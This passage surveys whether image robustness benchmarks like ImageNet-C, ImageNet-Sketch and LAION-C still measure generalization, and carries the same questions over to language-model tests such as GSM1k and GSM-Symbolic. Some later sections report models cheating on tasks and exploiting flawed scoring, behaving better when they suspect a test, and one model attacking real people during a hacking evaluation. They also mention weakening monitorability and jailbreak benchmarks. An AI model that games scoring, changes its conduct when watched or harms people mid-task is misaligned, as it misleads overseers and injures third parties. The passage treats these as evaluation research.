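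Very few web images were deleted for ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, because few were closer to those test sets than ImageNet's own photographs were. By this measure, the web data had not made the three sets much more familiar to models, and the problem was largely confined to drawings and other artwork.

But the rule deletes a sketch of a dog only if it is very similar to one in the test set. Sketches of other things stay, and so do dogs drawn differently. The researchers pointed this out, and asked whether a model could learn about sketches from drawn cats and about dogs from photographs, and then combine the two. They did not claim to have measured true out-of-distribution performance, because that would require removing the whole domain. They saw no obvious boundary for it, since a photograph of a tattoo, for example, also contains a drawing.

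### Other images in the same style

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al.) separated natural images from renditions and removed the renditions from the training data. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, even if it was blurry or had a fake background, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm was ambiguous.

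They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and applied them to the 200 million images. The classifiers assigned an image to a class only when their confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that 98% of assignments on held-out images were correct. This left almost two thirds of the collection unassigned but produced two clean training sets: LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images.

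By the same strict standard, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The researchers also found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the data left in the 2023 experiment after the deletions for all the test sets combined. Those deletions had removed the closest matches to the test images but left most of the renditions.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds. The rendition scores below are averages over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, a collection of objects in several styles. The last column uses cleaned versions of the test sets, because the originals were also mixed. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they labelled by hand, for instance, 859 were clearly renditions.

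| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural, photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |

The first two models did about equally well on photographs, but on the cleaned renditions the model trained only on photographs reached less than half the accuracy of the other. The ratio of their accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images.

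The bottom row is the best evidence that renditions themselves raised accuracy. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored the accuracy, with no other change to the recipe. This required a mixture of about 23% renditions, though, while the random web sample reached the same level with an estimated 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that the many ambiguous images in the web sample also helped.

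They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization. This is mostly right for renditions, and it agrees with Shi and colleagues, who found that CLIP's advantage largely disappears after accounting for its training data. But "illusion" is too strong in some respects. An accuracy of 17.8% on test sets with hundreds of classes is far above chance. The models also learned something about drawings from photographs, since those trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The researchers themselves say that CLIP generalizes slightly.

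The result also applies only to artwork. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural were as far above the line for ImageNet models as those trained on the full web data, so drawings in the training data cannot explain CLIP's effective robustness on these test sets. Perhaps the web data also contains enough photographs taken from odd angles or in untidy rooms for ObjectNet to resemble it. Testing this would require a classifier for such photographs, which are harder to define than sketches.

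It is also uncertain whether the pattern holds at larger scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected it to hold for larger training sets because it was so stable across the sizes they tested. But they worked with one fairly small network design, and current encoders train on more than a hundred times as many images as their largest experiment.

### LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions in ImageNet-C to be new to the model. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of those corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage. They built *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C.

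They kept the older benchmark's procedure, including its five levels of intensity, but chose distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- mosaic, which replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour;
- glitches, which shift strips of the picture sideways and separate its colours;
- vertical lines, which redraw the picture as short, bent line segments;
- geometric shapes, which cover it with overlapping circles, squares and stars;
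- stickers, which cover it with patches from other photographs;
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The test has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too. It has 273 photographs per class and more than 130,000 distorted images in total.

To check that the new images were less familiar, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also less accurate on LAION-C. Neither result is conclusive, because the features came from a CLIP network, which may represent strange images poorly, and accuracy can fall because the distortion has destroyed the object. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object.

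The researchers addressed the second problem by fine-tuning a web-trained network on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so these images still contained enough information to identify the class. The experiment also shows that LAION-C could easily lose its value if a few hundred thousand similar images entered a model's training data. The researchers ask people not to train on it except for analysis.

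The study tested 58 vision models, and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. It also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students completed 11,400 trials in total and could earn a small cash bonus for good performance.

| Accuracy on LAION-C (%) | All six distortions | Mosaic | Glitches | Checkerboard | Shapes |
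|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 |

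The best models beat the best person overall, mainly because they did better on the checkerboard and on distortions that cover the object. People were still slightly better on mosaics and glitches. A few years earlier, people had done far better than any model on distorted images.

These results suggest that web training provides more than familiarity with the test. The fine-tuned CLIP network scored almost three times as high as ResNet-50 on distortions that CLIP had probably rarely seen. But the two networks also differ in size, design and training recipe, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

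There is also some doubt about what the models recognised. When stickers or shapes hide nearly the whole object, a model can still score well by using the visible background, and Li and colleagues think the best models did so. They also compared the mistakes of models and people with a measure called error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies. Complete agreement gives $\kappa = 1$, but the values for models and people stayed below 0.5. A model that identifies a boat from the remaining patches of sea has coped with the distortion, but it might fail on a boat in a car park, which is the kind of photograph that ObjectNet's makers wanted to test.

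GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations behind the commercial models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current systems would do on LAION-C.

### Which of the old sets appear in recent work

Developers of vision models still report scores on most of the old test sets, but they don't all use them for the same purpose.

Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is a successor to CLIP trained on a collection of 10 billion web images. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) list ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet beside ImageNet as common benchmarks for zero-shot classification, and do not present the scores as a test of robustness. The largest model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on ObjectNet. ObjectNet has fewer classes, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model recognizes objects better in unusual positions. Still, networks in 2019 scored 40 to 45 points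 lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) does use the word "robustness", reporting "86.6 average zero-shot ImageNet robustness" in its abstract. A single average of this kind rises whenever a model gets better at recognising objects in general, so it does not separate robustness from general accuracy, as Taori and colleagues had tried to do.

*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a Meta model that learns from images without captions, makes the fullest use of the older test sets. The paper leaves the network unchanged, fits a simple classifier to its features using ImageNet's labelled photographs, and tests the classifier's out-of-distribution robustness on those sets. It does the same for competing models. The network may have seen many sketches, but the classifier has never seen a labelled one, so part of the original shift remains.

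| Accuracy (%), except last column | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, the predecessor | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

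The three newest models are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNetV2 and 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, so those sets no longer help in choosing between them. The gap is wider on ImageNet-A and widest on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are supposed to be the most familiar. DINOv3 has the lowest error on ImageNet-C despite scoring below both competitors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C is therefore not saturated for these models, although the differences may partly reflect how often each one was trained on corrupted images.

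On ObjectNet, SigLIP 2 scores 88.0% in its developers' zero-shot test but 78.6% with a classifier fitted to ImageNet, even though the fitted classifier does better on ImageNet itself. The two scores come from different papers, which may have handled the class names differently, but CLIP showed the same pattern in 2021, when fitting it to ImageNet lowered its accuracy on ObjectNet. The old test sets can apparently still show when a model loses accuracy from being adapted to a narrow dataset.

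*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which concerns resistance to adversarial attacks, evaluates on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. For the sketches, it gives the model captions that combine "This is a sketch of a" with the class name. This is sensible for a model that has already learned what sketches look like, but the test was difficult in 2019 because networks had not learned this.

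Other developers report only ordinary ImageNet accuracy when they test classification. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses the ImageNet validation set to judge how well an encoder represents whole images. *MoE-ViE* (2026) compares five encoders by fitting classifiers to ImageNet, and four of them score between 88.3% and 88.9%. A harder test could distinguish such encoders more clearly, but researchers do not necessarily choose one of the old test sets for this.

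Many researchers now look elsewhere for unfamiliar data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still describes tests that corrupt images or change their style, but its examples of difficult real-world inputs include medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. *OODBench* (2026) tests such models on separate in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. GPT-4o scores about 93 on the in-distribution set, but 58 and 42 on two versions of the out-of-distribution set.

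Current commercial models also show a drop. *AdaLoop* (October 2026) reported results on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as completing jigsaws and folding shapes.

| Accuracy on VisRO (%) | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 48.7 |

These three models were evaluated on the benchmark without being trained on it, and their developers do not publish their training data. "In-distribution" must therefore refer to the benchmark's own data. It is uncertain how unfamiliar the other tasks were to any of the models, and those tasks may simply be harder.

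### Expired tests or useful comparisons

Arguably, the datasets became outdated but the method of building them did not. LAION-C is the best example. It keeps nearly everything from ImageNet-C except the corruptions, and it again revealed large differences between models. Among nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other out-of-distribution sets. The associated way of reporting results is also still in use. For example, DINOv3 reports effective robustness for object detection on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of object as a standard detection dataset but shows them under six shifts.

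But the method has become harder to apply. Hendrycks and Dietterich could choose ordinary noise and blur because they knew what ImageNet contained. Li and colleagues had to look for distortions so artificial that hardly anyone would post them online, so users are unlikely to encounter them either. They could also measure how far their images were from LAION only because LAION is public. For a commercial model with private training data, neither the old nor the new images are guaranteed to be unfamiliar.

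The other reading is that the old sets still provide useful comparisons. The makers of LAION-C supply some evidence for this as well. They ranked 40 models that were at least 60% accurate on ImageNet-C, and compared the ranking with the one on LAION-C. Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two tests therefore agreed on

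$$\frac{1 + 0.66}{2} = 83\%$$

of the pairs. Someone with only ImageNet-C scores would usually have picked the model that also did better on the new distortions. But better models tend to do better on any image test, so this agreement does not show that ImageNet-C still measures generalization to unfamiliar data.

Web data had made ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch familiar to models. In a 2024 experiment with LAION-Natural, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from the training data, and both sets worked as out-of-distribution tests again. An old test set thus remains useful for its original purpose if researchers can control what the model learns from. For a finished web-trained model, ImageNet-Sketch tests how well it recognises drawings. That matters to people who need drawings recognised, but it is weak evidence about how the model would handle something new.

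That kind of control takes a lot of computing. The 28 or so small CLIP models in the 2024 study took about 8,000 hours on A100 chips, and the photograph-only runs used at most 57 million images per model. Few research groups would have the computing power to repeat the experiment with the 10 billion images behind SigLIP 2.

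## Testing habits carried over to language models

Few people outside the companies that build large language models can control their training data, so researchers usually have to change a test to find out whether a model can solve a kind of problem or has merely seen the questions. They write a new version of the test, or alter the questions while keeping the steps of the solution. When a developer says that a model resists attack, researchers try attacks that the defence did not anticipate. Robustness researchers did all of this with image classifiers, but language-model researchers may have reached the same ideas separately or taken them from older work in statistics and computer security.

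### A fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. OpenAI published it in 2021 and reserved 1,319 of the problems for testing. By June 2024 the best models' reported scores were above 95%, but the problems and their solutions had been online for years, so some models might have learned the answers in training.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this with a new set called GSM1k. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. After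 a further audit, 1,375 problems were left. Language models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

ImageNetV2 had shown that a copy of a benchmark can easily turn out harder than the original, and Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets, although such old models solve few problems from either.

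Accuracy fell by up to 8% on GSM1k. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. This pattern is more informative than the one on ImageNetV2, where every classifier lost accuracy and the ranking hardly changed. If the new problems were simply harder, the GPT and Claude models should have lost accuracy too.

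To see whether memorised questions explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. For a problem of $c$ characters, split into tokens $x_i$, they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

which is higher when the model gives the exact wording a higher probability. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The models with the lowest and highest values were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their drops were similar. The Llemma models, whose training data are public, had seen a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions were only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. The last of these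 is the kind of overfitting that Recht and colleagues had looked for in ImageNet classifiers and had not found.

A model whose score drops can still do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. The drop may also have causes other than the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that imperfect matching would produce the same gap, as would habits fitted to GSM8K's writing style. It proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using features unrelated to memorisation. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the matching had worked, while much higher accuracy would cast doubt on every comparison between the sets.

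Zhang and colleagues explicitly link their work to robustness research, calling the ImageNetV2 study "a major inspiration". Outside language research, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) mentions the study's result on rankings, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites the study along with two follow-ups.

The statistics behind a fresh test set are much older than the work of Recht and colleagues. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that for a test score to be a sound estimate of a model's error on new data, the test data must have played no part in building the model, must be independent draws from the population of interest, and must be numerous enough. A fresh test set restores the independence that a public one has lost. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace public contests with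 hidden test data to DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the late 1980s, and many of the principles to a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition. Recht and colleagues added an audit of a test that a whole field had been reusing for years.

GSM1k can still detect memorisation of GSM8K in smaller models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2–7% on GSM1k for SDAR-Chat, a family of instruction-following models that had scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K. The test is much less useful for the strongest models, because one that solves 99% of fresh problems can score at most one point higher on the old ones, however many it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to tell new models apart. Testing frontier models this way now requires fresh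 versions of much harder tests, which take experts to write.

### New numbers in old problems

Altering existing questions takes less work. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions to ensure, for example, that the answer was still a whole number. They then generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models on all 5,000.

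Changing the numbers in a problem is only loosely parallel to ImageNet-C, because it changes the correct answer and preserves only the steps that lead to it, whereas adding fog to a photograph doesn't change its correct label. Another version of the test is closer to ImageNet-C because it adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

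| Accuracy (%) | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers made more. They suggested that language models do not reason logically but imitate solution steps from their training data. They also wrote that every model did worse on the variants, which overstates their results because GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's improved.

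The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, and did so for every model in the table. Eight worked solutions of the same problem with different numbers helped some weak models but not several that had done better on GSM8K. Some of the answers may be excusable, since people seldom mention a fact for no reason and a model might sensibly try to use it, but that hardly excuses subtracting the small kiwis from a count of kiwis.

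Most of the dispute concerns the smaller drops in the middle column. The original score rests on only 100 problems. A model that solves 87% of such problems in the long run would, on random sets of 100, have scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and asked whether the scores on the 50 new sets differed from it. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score and the new scores are both uncertain. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, which they do not accept.

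Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. They allowed for the fact that a problem and its 50 variants are about equally hard, by fitting

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{variant} + u_q,$$

where "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ is the difficulty of template $q$. For only 8 of the 20 models was $\beta_1$ distinguishable from zero.

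Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference that Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged unimportant. When they added the size of the numbers to the equation, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. Different prompts removed the effect in five of the eight. Some of these prompts had the model write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. For two models, the only explanation they could find was patterns learned in training.

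This does not prove that the other twelve models were unaffected, because a hundred templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably. The models were also all small, and none was recent. But the criticism seriously weakens a general claim about reasoning. The variants were a little harder than the originals, as the ImageNetV2 photographs had been, although both teams had tried to prevent this.

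Długosz and colleagues took their remedy from psycholinguistics. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned that experimenters were drawing conclusions about language in general from the particular words they had chosen. Later researchers adopted models with a term like $u_q$ to avoid this.

Paired tests offer another safeguard. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrites maths problems in emotional language, so the answer does stay the same, and compares each problem with its own rewritten version. If the rewriting breaks $a$ problems that the model used to solve and fixes $b$ that it used to get wrong, McNemar's test computes

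$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a change breaks 20 problems and fixes none. Then $\chi^2$ is 20, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. If it breaks 110 and fixes 90, the net loss is again 20 problems, but $\chi^2$ is only 2, which chance could easily produce.

Later results suggest that sensitivity to new numbers has shrunk, at least when models write out their reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) ran GSM-Symbolic on three models and found an average drop of 1.4 points with written steps and 4.3 without. On variations of another simple puzzle, *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did much better than ordinary ones. Smaller models trained on the output of these reasoning models also improved, but their scores still varied widely between versions of the puzzle.

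There is little sign that this habit came from image robustness. Mirzadeh and colleagues discuss GSM1k, which links them indirectly to ImageNetV2, but they cite no work on image robustness. The earlier work they name consists of language-model studies that had already changed the numbers in maths problems or inserted irrelevant text. Independent invention is more likely, since altering a question to see whether a pupil has understood it is an obvious idea.

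Templates have their own weakness, since anyone can use them to produce training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a Phi model on 10,000 generated problems, each made harder by one extra clause. The model got slightly better at problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses. A developer who did the same with the ordinary templates could raise a model's GSM-Symbolic score without making it better at anything else.

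### Attackers who know the defence

New numbers are not chosen to make a model fail, whereas an attacker's inputs are. Suppose a classifier $f$ should still give the right label $y_i$ after an attacker has altered the input $x_i$, and let $A$ be the set of alterations $a$ that the attacker could make. The accuracy that matters is

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

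which counts an input as safe only if every alteration fails. A real test tries some of $A$, so its score can be too high but never too low. If the testers use only attacks that the defence was built to stop, the score may be much too high. The principle of adaptive evaluation is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the defence and to look for attacks that work against it in particular.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 study by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, follows part of this principle. The researchers trained language models with between 7 million and about 1 billion parameters to classify texts such as emails and film reviews. They then trained the models further on texts altered by an attack, and tested them with a stronger version of the same attack. After ten rounds of this training on film reviews, the stronger attack still succeeded about half the time against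 the smaller models but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Against a different, stronger kind of attack, only the larger models kept some protection. Testing with the training attack alone would have missed this difference. But these were standard attacks, and in a fully adaptive test someone would study each defence and design an attack around it.

The models are tiny by 2026 standards, but the principle does not depend on their size or design, and any claim that a defence works should still meet it. This has become harder because a chatbot accepts almost any text, which makes $A$ enormous. A failed attempt to break a defence therefore shows only that those testers did not break it with the time and money they had.

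The assumption that an opponent knows how a system works also predates image research. Security engineers have long relied on it, and it is usually credited to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Researchers who attacked image classifiers applied it to machine learning, but those who test language models could have learned it directly from computer security.

In some cases the model itself might get around a defence. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and block harmful steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

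### Models that recognise a test

An ImageNet classifier processes a test photograph the same way it processes any other. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore list conditions on the test data and assume that the tested model is the same $f$ that people will use. But a language model may infer from a prompt that someone is testing it, and act differently.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes models' growing resistance to oversight. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

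A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its models during its own audits, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much.

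One small experiment measured such a change by altering the surface of a task. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line does not change what counts as honest conduct. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. These figures come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The 34% may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 ordinarily cheats, since the model may have treated some of the runs without the line as possible tests.

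The same post shows how this can distort a comparison between models. On tasks built to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice had the impression that it exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

Writing a new version of the test would not help much here. GSM1k works because a model cannot have memorised problems that were written after it was trained. But a model that recognises the general style of a safety test can recognise a new one too, much as a classifier trained on many sketches can classify a sketch it has never seen. Testers would need scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and those become harder to write as models get better at spotting tests.

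Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it.

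## Whether robustness benchmarks measure safety or general capability

A benchmark can stay in use for years without making AI any safer. If more capable models always score higher on it, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, named for this practice, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined allow it. The benchmarks they examined included ImageNet-A, which Basart and a co-author, Hendrycks, had helped to build.

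### A capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and the school arithmetic of GSM8K. They put the scores in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then took the first principal component of the matrix, which is the set of weights $v_j$, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models out as far as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

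$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and this single score captured 70.8% of the variance in the matrix. A reader later asked why they had not averaged the benchmarks instead. One author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but an average would probably lead to similar conclusions.

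The next step compares two rankings of the same models, one by capability score and one by score on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues reversed the safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $m$ is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

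Ren and colleagues would write a correlation of 0.8 as 80% and call it the benchmark's capabilities correlation. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

### The results for robustness

| Test | What the model has to deal with | Capabilities correlation (%) |
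|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an older network got wrong | 97.9 |
| Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | tiny pixel changes computed to mislead the network | −41.8 |
| ANLI | questions about inference, written to fool older language models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE | language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5 |
| AdvGLUE++ | the same idea with stronger changes | 45.8 |
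| Human-written jailbreaks | prompts meant to make a chatbot help with something harmful | −31.4 |
| TAP | jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8 |
| GCG | jailbreaks found by a gradient-based search | −28.4 |

By this measure, ImageNet-A ranks image classifiers almost exactly as ordinary ImageNet does. ANLI is its closest counterpart in language, since its makers also selected examples that fooled the models current at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that both benchmarks may once have measured something other than general capability but no longer do. For AdvGLUE, they also checked the unaltered tasks, which had a 61.7% correlation with general capability, and found that adding typos and paraphrases had not lowered the correlation.

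The −41.8% figure for gradient-based attacks is harder to interpret because Ren and colleagues used different networks for the two image tests. They ran ImageNet-A on 63 ordinary networks and the attacks on a separate set of adversarially trained ones, many of which were copies of one architecture trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs while raising resistance to attack, so the negative figure probably reflects that trade-off more than any tendency for better classifiers to be easier to attack.

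In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues looked only at networks trained against fairly strong attacks. Among these, the more accurate networks also resisted attacks better. Ordinary networks all did badly against attacks, however accurate they were. General progress had not solved the problem, but it did help networks that had been trained against attacks.

The jailbreak results call for some caution too. Two of the three correlations are weaker than about 39% in either direction, so with only 26 models they could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than "dynamic" attacks, but the jailbreaks in their study were fixed too, since others had prepared the prompts in advance. The difference may have more to do with what a model must do to pass. ANLI and AdvGLUE require the right answer to a hard question,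 whereas a jailbreak test requires a refusal, which even a weak model can produce.

### Calibration: two metrics, opposite answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Calibration is directly relevant to the silent failures that worried Amodei and colleagues in 2016. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. They also use the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which compares only confidence and accuracy. Lower values are better on both measures.

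On ImageNet, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 98.5% with accuracy, and RMS calibration error one of 15.2%. On MMLU, the figures for chat models were 95.5% and 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If $C$ is the model's confidence and $P$ is its actual accuracy at that level of confidence, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(P - C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

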